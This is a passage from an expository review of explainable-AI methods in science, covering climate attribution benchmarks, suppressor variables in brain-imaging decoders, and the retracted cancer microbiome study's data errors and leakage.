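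Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, found a related trade-off in climate data. They trained networks to recognise the decade of a temperature map and rated explanation methods on five properties. They measured robustness by adding noise to the input and faithfulness by masking the marked pixels, much as Peters's checks do. Maps rate well on complexity, despite its name, when they concentrate on a few features, and on localisation when they have high scores in a region where experts expect them. For randomisation, they used the test with altered weights and checked that the map changes when it explains a different decade.

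Integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input did well on faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation. Gradient maps and their smoothed versions showed the reverse. On one of the two networks, every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for robustness, where 0 is the score of a random map and 1 is perfect, so robustness hardly distinguished them. Localisation has the same drawback as Peters's plausibility requirement, since it penalises a map that correctly shows the model relying on a shortcut.

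### Disagreement and three families of methods

Bommer and colleagues also compared two explanations of the same prediction for 2068. In parts of the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling was thought to help identify the decade, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) and LRP gave scores with opposite signs. One map therefore showed those areas supporting the prediction, while the other showed them counting against it. The two maps agreed on features in Australia and Antarctica.

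In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied such conflicts by comparing six popular explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, on tables, text and images. They measured, among other things, how many top features two methods shared and whether both gave those features the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed. Many of the practitioners they asked said they handled disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

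Some of this disagreement is not error, as with the genetic risk score, where two different sets of scores were both correct. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of moving fluid that is famous for its chaotic behaviour. Three equations govern it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

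The researchers trained a network to forecast *x*, *y* and *z* a short time ahead. They calculated from the equations alone how a small change in each quantity would affect the later state. They then put these true rates of change into the formulas of different explanation methods, which gave each kind of method a reference that did not depend on the network.

The seven methods fell into three families. Gradient maps measure a rate of change. Gradient times input and LRP in effect weight that rate by the current state, with a baseline built into the method. Integrated gradients and Shapley values measure contributions from a baseline that the user chooses. For every method except the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signed scores from the gradient maps were almost unrelated to those from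 gradient times input and LRP.

### A question that attribution scores cannot settle

Sorting methods into families does not help if users cannot answer their question from the scores. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than guessing on some common questions, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

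A single feature is enough to see why. Take two models,

$$g(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

and explain their outputs at *x* = 1 against a baseline of 0. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since the scores must add up to the difference, and there is only one feature, both methods give it a score of 1 in both models. Now raise *x* to 1.1. The output of *g* rises to 1.1, and that of *h* falls to 0.88. Nobody could have told the models apart from their scores.

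The theorem assumes that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, as they did here. It also assumes that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores, which lets the argument extend to many features. Finally, it assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input, as *h* does. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Gradient maps do not satisfy the first assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. The gradient of *h* at *x* = 1 is −1, which correctly shows that the output falls as *x* increases from there.

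The theorem describes a worst case and does not establish how often trained networks behave like *h*, but the ocean benchmark suggests that the problem is not confined to contrived examples. The gradients there had almost no correlation with the true contributions, so knowing a region's contribution would have been little help in predicting the effect of further warming. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, where possible, running the model on suitable inputs. For both *g* and *h*, comparing the outputs at 1 and 1.1 answers the question.

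### When agreement between methods is evidence

Agreement between methods, one of the checks on Peters's list, is persuasive if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two methods each pick out the wrong region in 20% of maps. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of maps, and even then they will not always pick the same wrong region. But if one method is a rewriting of the other, they will always agree, including in the 20% of maps where both are wrong.

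The ocean benchmark was close to the second case. Its four best methods all multiply the input by some form of gradient. For that kind of network, gradient times input and the z rule are mathematically equivalent, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right. In the study of baselines, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, which Mamalakis and colleagues attribute to the simple network and the nearly linear task.

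Methods with different formulas can still share sources of error. If they use the same unsuitable baseline, they will explain the prediction through the same unsuitable comparison. SHAP and integrated gradients also both run the network on artificial inputs, such as a mixture of two temperature maps that could never occur in nature. A network may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data, which could distort both explanations in similar ways. The two methods agree perfectly on the question about *g* and *h*, even though both fail on it.

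Higgs and colleagues describe a more encouraging case, a 2023 study in which Ham and colleagues masked patches of rainfall maps to see which ones affected a network's estimate of global temperature. The results were consistent with SHAP and integrated gradients. Masking does not use gradients, so this agreement rules out errors that come only from gradients. It does not rule out problems caused by unrealistic inputs, because a rainfall map with a blank patch is also unrealistic.

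Methods with less in common make more independent errors, but they are also more likely to measure different things, so a disagreement between them may not indicate an error. Researchers can get around this by using each explanation to predict the result of the same experiment. If two maps disagree about the North Atlantic, for example, researchers can replace the temperatures in that region with those from a similar year and see how the network's output changes. After the experiment, they no longer need the methods to agree. Even full agreement would show only that the explanations describe the model, which could still be wrong about the climate.

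### Faults behind accurate forecasts

The Lorenz network's forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variation in its test data. Yet Higgs and colleagues found that its explanations tended to match the physical references least well in calm regions of the system, where its forecasts were best. For gradient maps, the mismatch comes from the network and not the explanation, because the gradient is exactly the network's own rate of change, so the network had learned the wrong sensitivities in those regions. It could still forecast accurately there because small errors do not grow quickly in calm regions.

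An explanation exposed a subtle error that neither the forecasts nor their test scores would reveal. The comparison worked because the researchers knew the equations. Weather scientists can make a similar comparison using conventional physical models, which can calculate how a small change in today's weather would affect tomorrow's. Higgs and colleagues report two examples. For the storm Xynthia, a 2025 study by Baño-Medina and colleagues found that an AI model and a physical one were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. In 2026, Tian and colleagues found that GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, was about ten times too sensitive to moisture and lacked the expected response to conditions upwind. Physical models are also imperfect, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the network is wrong, but it gives researchers something specific to investigate.

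In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2025), Mengaldo argues that if a model forecasts better than existing methods and its explanation differs from what experts believe, the difference may start a scientific investigation, which he hopes will sometimes lead to a discovery. He requires explanations to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to scientists, and he assumes that the model has learned causes and not just correlations. He acknowledges that this assumption may fail and that attribution maps can change with the choice of region or variables.

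His example is a thought experiment about a network that predicts heatwaves in the Indochina Peninsula. The explanation, which ChatGPT put into words, points to rising temperatures, high pressure and water vapour in the preceding days. These are known signs of a coming heatwave, so the example illustrates the procedure but contains no new finding.

When an explanation surprises experts, the cause could be a real pattern in the climate, a flaw in the network, an error in the method or an unexpected baseline. Mengaldo's conditions are meant to rule out every cause but the first, but researchers will rarely know beforehand that the conditions hold. His proposal is more convincing if the explanation only has to suggest something to test. In the study of baselines, for example, the high latitudes had warmed strongly since the nineteenth century but received almost no credit for the network's estimate.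 Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide to global warming. Researchers could test this by averaging several simulations to reduce the fluctuations and training a new network on the result. If the suggestion is right, the high latitudes should receive more credit.

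## Brain imaging: faithful explanations that mislead about the brain

The climate benchmarks tested whether explanations describe a model correctly. Brain researchers often also want to learn about the brain, and a correct description of the model can mislead them about it. They record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or with a scanner (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). They then train a model called a decoder to infer from the recordings what a person is doing, such as imagining a movement of the left or right hand. Many decoders are linear, meaning they multiply each sensor's reading by a weight and add up the results. Anyone can read the weights, and researchers have often taken a large weight as a sign that the brain area at that sensor takes part in the task.

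*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this inference can fail even for the best possible decoder. The mistake is harmless in a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because only decoding accuracy matters. But a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

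### Subtracting a heartbeat

In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal *s* that depends on the task, mixed with a strong heartbeat *d*. A second sensor records only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Let *s* be +1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, which leaves exactly *s*. For example, if *s* is 1 and *d* is 3, the readings are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1. The weights are 1 and −1, so the second sensor gets a weight as large as the first sensor's, although it has no connection with the task. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

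The weights are a faithful explanation because the decoder does subtract the second reading. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent and each has a variance of 1, setting the second weight to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 1. A perturbation test like the one on Peters's list would therefore confirm that the decoder depends on the second sensor. Using an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, would not prevent the misreading, because this decoder is already a very simple one.

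### From weights to patterns

To find out which sensors contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the sensors' covariance matrix, a table of how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair varies together. Here the first sensor has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the heartbeat:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

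The result, called an activation pattern, correctly assigns zero to the second sensor. For a decoder with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each sensor and that output. The heartbeat cancels out of the output, so the second sensor's covariance with the output is zero.

An activation pattern shows which sensors contain the signal, but someone auditing the decoder needs the weights to see which sensors it uses. Suppose a third sensor records the signal plus some noise of its own. The decoder already recovers the signal perfectly from the first two sensors, so it gives the third a weight of 0, even though the third sensor's value in the pattern is 1.

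Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distracting source 60% and random noise the rest. The weights of a standard classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two variants that penalise large weights reached 0.65 and 0.76, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were consistently large in one corner of the sensor grid where nothing related to the task was happening, so repeating the experiment would have made a researcher more confident in this false result.

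They also extracted five rhythmic signals from a real EEG recording of a person resting with closed eyes. A single source inside the head could account for each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but for the weights the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56. The weights were always largest over the middle of the head, although some of the signals came from visual areas at the back. A researcher who expected activity in the motor cortex, which lies near the middle, might have taken these weights as confirmation.

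Activation patterns have limits too. If the decoder extracts the signal poorly, the leftover noise shows up in the pattern. A pattern also marks areas whose activity only accompanies the process under study, so it shows which areas are associated with the process but not what they do.

### How common explanation methods treat a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically how popular explanation methods score a suppressor. They used a more general two-feature problem in which the noise in the features is only partly correlated. The best classifier has the weights

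$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two features, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of that noise, and *α* sets the overall scale. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. In one of their examples, the suppressor's weight is about 0.9 and the informative feature's about 0.4. Part of that gap is a matter of units, because the suppressor varies less. With both features on a common scale, it would have a little over half the weight of the informative one.

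For the heartbeat decoder, with a baseline of zero where a method needs one, the methods give these results:

| Method | What it measures | Result for the second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Effect of changing its reading alone | Negative |
| Integrated gradients, usual version of SHAP | Its contribution relative to the baseline | Minus its reading |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling its readings between cases | Error rises from 0 to 2 |
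| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that flips the answer | Both readings change |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output if every case had a given reading | Falls as the reading rises |
| Marginal plot | Average output of the cases that really had a given reading | Always 0 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance with the output | 0 |

The two kinds of plot show why the methods differ. A partial dependence plot sets the second reading to 3 in every case and leaves the first unchanged, as if the heartbeat had reached only one sensor. A marginal plot uses only the cases in which the second sensor read 3, and in those cases the heartbeat also added 3 to the first sensor. Wilming and colleagues found that every method that gave the suppressor zero importance used the correlations in the training data.

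One version of SHAP takes the correlations into account and still credits the suppressor. Suppose *s* is 1 and *d* is −1, so the sensors read 0 and −1 and the decoder's output is 1. If only one reading is known, whichever it is, both conditions are equally likely and the expected output is 0. The sensor that comes second in the ordering therefore gets all the credit for the output of 1, and averaging over the two orderings gives each sensor 0.5. This describes the decoder reasonably well, because it needs both sensors to identify the condition. But a reader would be wrong to take the second sensor's 0.5 as evidence of brain activity related to the task.

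The analysis covers only two features and a linear model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study from the same group, found that SHAP, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation also failed to rule out suppressors. The paper acknowledges that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

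### Sound models that look flawed

Suppressors can also make people reject a good model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might see age marked as important and discard the model.

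In the study of hospital clinicians, heat maps that marked low bone density were a warning that a biased model relied on age. But a sound model could mark the same bones because it was correcting for age, and clinicians could not tell the two models apart from the map alone. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where a model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from other features.

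One way to tell a suppressor from a shortcut is to check whether the feature predicts the label by itself. The word "Posting" predicted which messages were about atheism, but the heartbeat does not predict the condition because it is equally strong in both. This check needs only labelled data, but the result may be less clear in practice because real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target.

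A suppressor can still cause errors when conditions change. If the heartbeat reaches the second sensor at half strength in a new laboratory, the decoder's output becomes *s* + *d*/2, which includes half the heartbeat. The doctor who is suspicious of age should therefore test the model on patients whose blood pressure varies with age in a different way before deciding whether to discard it.

### What should an importance score mean?

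Haufe and colleagues think these misreadings persist because developers usually design a method first and then look for uses. LIME's developers, for example, did not define which features would be correct to highlight, so in effect importance means whatever LIME highlights. Haufe and colleagues recommend starting with what the user needs to know. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, while a physician may want to know whether a feature has any biological relevance. Researchers would then state the question formally, design a method to answer it, and test the method mathematically and on data with known answers before considering qualities such as robustness.

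They also propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property, which a method satisfies if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for diagnosing model faults, making scientific discoveries and choosing where to intervene.

The requirement seems too strict for some discoveries, because it considers each feature separately. Suppose a disease affects exactly those people who carry one of two genetic variants but not both. If half the population carries each variant, independently of the other, then neither variant is associated with the disease by itself. A method that satisfied the requirement would therefore give both zero importance, although together they determine who becomes ill. Wilming and colleagues left such interactions for future work. The example supports the broader call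 for definitions, since a search for single markers needs a different definition from a search for interactions.

### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that the problem is more general. A reliability test compares a model's predictions with what happens in the world, and a faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so the two together cannot justify a claim about a mechanism. They accept that scientists may rely on a model's predictions without such a comparison.

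They support this with three cases. In the first, as with the laterality markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, the misleading feature stops working at new hospitals. In the second, the misleading feature, which might be patient positioning, predicts the disease in every population researchers can test. A model that detected the disease and one that detected only the positioning would then make identical predictions on all the available data, so validation could not tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but the data contain no such patient. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward where staff position every patient the same way. Both approaches require knowledge that neither the model nor its explanation provides.

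In the third case, the model is right for every possible input. Two such models can work through different internal steps, so faithful explanations of them would differ. At most one of these explanations can match the phenomenon, even though both models are perfectly reliable and both explanations perfectly faithful. The heartbeat decoder is a small version of this problem. It recovers the signal without error and its weights describe it exactly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the brain activity at the second sensor reflected the task.

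Oh and Jin conclude that reliability and faithfulness cannot justify a belief about structure, because both could be just as good if the belief were false. This is too strong as a general rule, because evidence can support a claim without ruling out every alternative. Suppose a scientist gives a 20% chance that a model uses the real mechanism, 30% that it uses a proxy that works everywhere she can test, and 50% that it uses a shortcut that fails at new sites. If the model passes its external tests, she can rule out the shortcut, which doubles the probability of the real mechanism to 40% and that of the proxy to 60%. But further tests of the same kind cannot change the two-to-three ratio between the mechanism and the proxy, so Oh and Jin are right that she needs other evidence to decide between them.

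Researchers might try to avoid the problem by building a known causal structure into the model before training. Oh and Jin reply that a faithful explanation would then show a structure the researchers had put there themselves.

### What outside evidence adds

Oh had been more optimistic in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, which describes a cycle in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis about the phenomenon, researchers test it, and the results help them choose and refine later explanations. The main example is Klein and colleagues' study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of their models drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Their analysis accounted for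 age, sex, body mass index, and differences between patient groups and staining methods.

The two papers are compatible in practice, since Oh and Jin also accept explanations as a source of hypotheses when outside evidence supports them. They differ in how much credit they give the explanation. The measured distances would support the claim about fat cells equally well if someone had measured them by chance. The explanation contributed the idea of measuring them, which is valuable in tissue with hundreds of measurable features.

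Outside evidence is enough only if it rules out the remaining alternatives. Measuring a marked feature directly can rule out a pure suppressor, because a suppressor does not differ between sick and healthy people. But if the measurements come from the same tissue collection that trained the model, the feature could still be a shortcut, because a difference in how the samples were obtained could explain both results. The adjustments for patient groups and staining reduce this risk, and samples from an independent source would reduce it further. Even a difference found in samples from every source would not show that fat cells harm the islets, since diabetes might instead cause the change in the tissue.

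Agreement with existing theory is weaker support, as the EEG weights over the middle of the head show. Oh and Jin leave open what counts as good corroboration, but the most direct evidence for claims about mechanisms comes from intervening on the phenomenon itself. In brain research, that could mean disrupting activity in the marked area and checking whether people do worse at the task.

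## The retracted cancer microbiome study: feature rankings and data leakage

The decoder weights in brain imaging were easy to misread because they often pointed to a plausible part of the brain. In a prominent cancer study, the features the models ranked highest made little biological sense, yet other researchers built on the results for years before *Nature* retracted the paper.

### Cancer types from traces of microbes

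In March 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*. They used the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of genetic sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. Sequencing a sample produces short fragments called reads. Most reads from a tumour are human, but a few may come from bacteria or viruses. The researchers counted the reads from each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples, then trained models to tell each cancer type from all the others.

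The retracted study reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of 33 cancer types. Most of its models were 95 to 100% accurate, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Accuracy can overstate how well a model detects a rare cancer. Adrenocortical carcinoma, which affects the adrenal gland, accounted for only 79 of about 18,000 samples, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right more than 99% of the time. But some models also recognised cancers from microbial DNA in blood, which raised hopes of a simple blood test. *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (Retraction Watch, 2024) reports that the study had been cited 610 times and was key to founding a start-up, Micronoma.

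### A shrimp virus at the top of the ranking

Each model came with a ranking of the genera that helped it most. Poore and colleagues made these rankings public in an online data browser, where Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, looked up the top entries. These examples come from the version of the data with the strictest removal of contaminants:

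| Cancer type | Top-ranked genus | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenocortical carcinoma | *Hepandensovirus* | Crustaceans |
| Bladder cancer | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Cervical cancer | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon cancer | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate cancer | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents in the sea |
| Uveal melanoma | *Thalassomonas* | Diseased coral |

The adrenal cancer model found about 96% of the cases. Its top-ranked genus was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp and had an importance score of 9,431, nearly ten times that of the next genus. The liver cancer model had a much more plausible ranking, led by the genus that includes the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of liver cancer. But only 40% of the samples it labelled as liver cancer really were. Anyone who judged the models by the plausibility of their top feature would have preferred the liver model,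 even though the adrenal model performed better.

Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer first posted their concerns as a preprint in January 2023, nearly three years after the study appeared. They do not say when the browser went online, so it is unclear how long outsiders could have seen the rankings before anyone objected in print.

Gihawi and Brewer then joined a larger group, including the computational biologist Steven Salzberg, to reanalyse the data. Gihawi and colleagues write that the implausible genera in the rankings led them to examine the models more closely, though the genera were not a fatal flaw in themselves. They found two errors, and the rankings pointed to only one of them.

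### Human reads counted as bacteria

The first error made the microbial counts far too high. Poore and colleagues started with reads that the archive's software had not matched to the human genome. This matching is imperfect, so many of the remaining reads were human. When Gihawi and colleagues compared these reads from three cancer types with a newer, complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer type.

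Poore and colleagues had searched for the leftover reads in a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. Their program assigned a read to a microbe if the two shared an exact stretch of at least 31 letters. Many of the genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain pieces of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so the program counted human reads that matched these pieces as bacterial.

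The original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per bladder sample, while the reanalysis found 36. Gihawi and colleagues traced the cause in one bladder tumour by searching its leftover reads against a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes. They got about 1.4 million matches, but 98% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the matches to about 11,000.

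A feature ranking would give little warning of this error. *Streptococcus* commonly lives in people, so nobody would be surprised to find it near the top, even though nearly all the reads assigned to it were human.

### Markers made from zeros

The second error arose when Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, which means adjusting them so that samples can be compared fairly. The adjustment was meant to remove batch effects, which are differences caused by how laboratories handle samples and can be mistaken for biological ones. Gihawi and colleagues found that the adjustment also gave many genera values that indicated the type of cancer.

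*Hepandensovirus* is the clearest example. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancer samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore identify most adrenal cancers by applying a single cut-off to this value, even though none of those samples had any reads from the virus.

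Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly where the normalisation went wrong. This invented example shows one way such a marker can arise. Five tumours contain no reads from a virus. Zero has no logarithm, so the software adds 0.5 to every count before taking logarithms. Centre A tends to report more microbial reads than centre B, so the software then subtracts 0.3 from all of A's values and adds 0.1 to all of B's.

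| Tumour | Cancer | Centre | Virus reads | log₂(reads + 0.5) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adrenal | A | 0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 2 | Adrenal | A | 0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 3 | Lung | B | 0 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 4 | Lung | B | 0 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | Breast | B | 0 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The rule "adrenal if the value is below −1.1" is now right every time. The software had no data on which tumours were adrenal, but all the adrenal tumours came from centre A, so correcting for the centre also distinguishes the cancer type. If the researchers correct all their samples before setting some aside for testing, the held-out samples contain the same pattern and the model classifies them correctly. An adrenal tumour from centre B would get a value of −0.9, and the model would miss it.

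To test how well models could detect cancers from such marks alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values from the 2020 study and trained new models with the original code. Half of the 32 models found at least 94% of their target cancers, and 14 matched or outperformed the published models.

### The defence and the retraction

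All 17 original authors and four others defended the findings in February 2024 in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and removing every affected genus left the models' performance almost unchanged. They attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis mainly to the newer human genome, which did not exist at the time of their study. That is a fair excuse for the mistake, but by offering it they conceded that many of the reads were human. A small share of contaminated genomes can also match a very large number of reads, because every sample is full of human DNA.

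Sepich-Poore and colleagues responded to the criticism of their normalisation by training models on samples from one sequencing centre at a time, using both the raw and the normalised counts. The two versions performed equally well and relied on similar genera. This is good evidence that the raw counts differed between cancer types, but it is a weak test for the error in the invented example. In that example, every sample from centre A gets the same correction, so the correction cannot help a model trained only on that centre, however much it helps when the centres are combined. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that cancer types were unevenly spread across sequencing centres and hospitals, and that correcting for these could in theory have leaked the cancer type, but they consider the effect minimal.

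Their strongest reply was a new analysis that removed human reads more strictly and used a list of 294 genera known to live in people or supported by stricter checks. Models still distinguished the cancer types well, with an average accuracy across types of about 83% for tumours and 78% for blood. If these results hold up, cancers may differ in their microbes even though the 2020 paper did not show it. However, contamination from hospitals and laboratories can also differ between cancer types, and it can include microbes that live in people.

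*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. In the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, the editors cite concerns about the robustness of particular microbial signatures. They say expert reviewers examined the criticisms and the authors' responses, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". They do not mention human reads or normalisation. All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Rob Knight, the corresponding author, maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

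The problems also affected other groups, because more than a dozen studies had reused the data. One of these studies had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew it in *Retraction Note* after an updated analysis did not reproduce their results.

### When an empty feature carries real information

Two of the co-authors of the defence later challenged the idea that a marker made from zeros must be an error. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, used a common transformation that looks at one sample at a time and never sees the labels:

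$$\mathrm{clr}(x_i) = \ln\frac{x_i}{g(x)}$$

Here *xᵢ* is the share of reads from microbe *i*, and *g(x)* is the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample. Zeros must again be replaced with a small number, here one millionth. In a simulation, the geometric mean was typically 0.018 in one class and 0.0009 in the other. A microbe that was absent from every sample therefore got a value of about −9.8 in the first class and −6.8 in the second, which separated the classes perfectly. The value reflects the rest of the sample, so a model may legitimately use it, but it contains no information about the absent microbe.

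Austin and Korem found similar associations for three of the four genera that Gihawi and colleagues highlighted, including *Hepandensovirus*. They conclude that the reanalysis did not prove leakage, but stress that they have not ruled it out or validated the 2020 results. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the 71 adrenal samples that shared one value to nine decimal places, because 71 tumours are unlikely to have the same mix of microbes. Something else the samples had in common, such as a sequencing centre, would better explain the shared value.

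In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) accepted their theoretical argument but called it a straw man, because the reanalysis had found two errors and did not rest on the normalisation error alone. This is not quite fair, since the reanalysis had claimed that either error was enough to invalidate the study. But the human reads are a serious problem whoever is right about the normalisation. Even on Austin and Korem's account, the top of the ranking would be biologically misleading, because a shrimp virus would appear there when the useful information was about the sample as a whole.

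### Having a ranking and acting on it

The rankings gave the kind of explanation that monitoring requires, correctly showing that the adrenal model relied on *Hepandensovirus*, which a biologist could see was odd. The original authors also had this information but defended the models. According to Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, they replied that the virus's normalised values differed by only 0.006, a difference they considered insignificant. But a model that classifies by cut-offs can use a difference of any size if it is consistent.

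Programs that assign reads to microbes often make mistakes, and Sepich-Poore and colleagues expect implausible assignments to remain a problem across the field for some time. If sound studies also produce strange names, a strange name is weak evidence of a fault, so it is understandable not to treat one as an alarm. But any of the groups that downloaded the data could easily have looked up the raw counts for the top-ranked genus, which were all zero with one exception. One of those groups published a signature for breast cancer survival that included *Methanothermus*, a microbe from hot deep-sea vents.

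The critics succeeded because they treated the ranking as a reason to look at the data, and because Poore and colleagues had shared their data and code. From the ranking alone, they could not have determined whether the virus appeared because of a misread sequence, a contaminated sample or the normalisation. The ranking also did not reveal the inflated counts for familiar bacteria, which the critics found by going back to the original reads.

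### Which kinds of leakage an explanation can reveal

If the normalisation did leak the cancer type into the data, the study is one of many such cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found data leakage or related faults in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. The version published in 2023 lists 294 papers, and their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by 2024. Individual reviews found faults in 53 of 100 papers in neuropsychiatry, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and all 62 in radiology. These figures do not give the rate for science as a whole, because they come from fields where someone had looked for errors.

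Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight kinds. Whether an explanation of the trained model could reveal the problem depends on the kind:

| Kind of leakage | Could an explanation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | No |
| Preparing training and test data together | Sometimes, if it leaves a mark on a feature that looks out of place |
| Choosing features with the test data included | Rarely, because the chosen features may all look reasonable |
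| Duplicates in the training and test sets | Usually not |
| A feature that would not be available in real use, such as a blood-pressure drug when predicting high blood pressure | Yes, if the reader knows what the feature means |
| Training on data from after the test period | Rarely, unless a feature gives away the date |
| Related cases in both sets, such as two scans of one patient | Rarely, unless the model visibly relies on something peculiar to the patient |
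| A test set that does not represent the cases of interest | No |

So many of the answers are negative because an explanation describes the model, while much leakage is a flaw in how the model is tested. Suppose a model is right about 70% of new patients and all the patients it saw in training. If 30% of the test set duplicates the training set, the measured accuracy will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%. Removing the duplicates from the test set lowers the measured accuracy to 70% but doesn't change the model, so any feature attribution for a given patient will stay the same. A ranking of influential training examples might show a test patient's own record at the top, but searching the data for identical records is simpler and more reliable.

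Kapoor and Narayanan's main case study is the prediction of civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple model that combines weighted factors into a probability. Several prominent papers then reported that more complex models, such as collections of decision trees, did much better. Kapoor and Narayanan found that these results were affected by leakage. In one influential study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the test data could contain information about the outcomes the model was meant to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

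This is the same kind of leakage as normalising the data before splitting them, but a feature ranking would probably not have raised suspicion. It would have listed variables such as national income and economic growth, which scholars already associate with civil war, and would not have distinguished recorded values from filled-in ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is a form, the model info sheet, in which researchers argue that their study is free of each kind of leakage. The form does not rely on explanations of the model.

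## Knot theory and antibiotics: explanations as hypotheses to be tested

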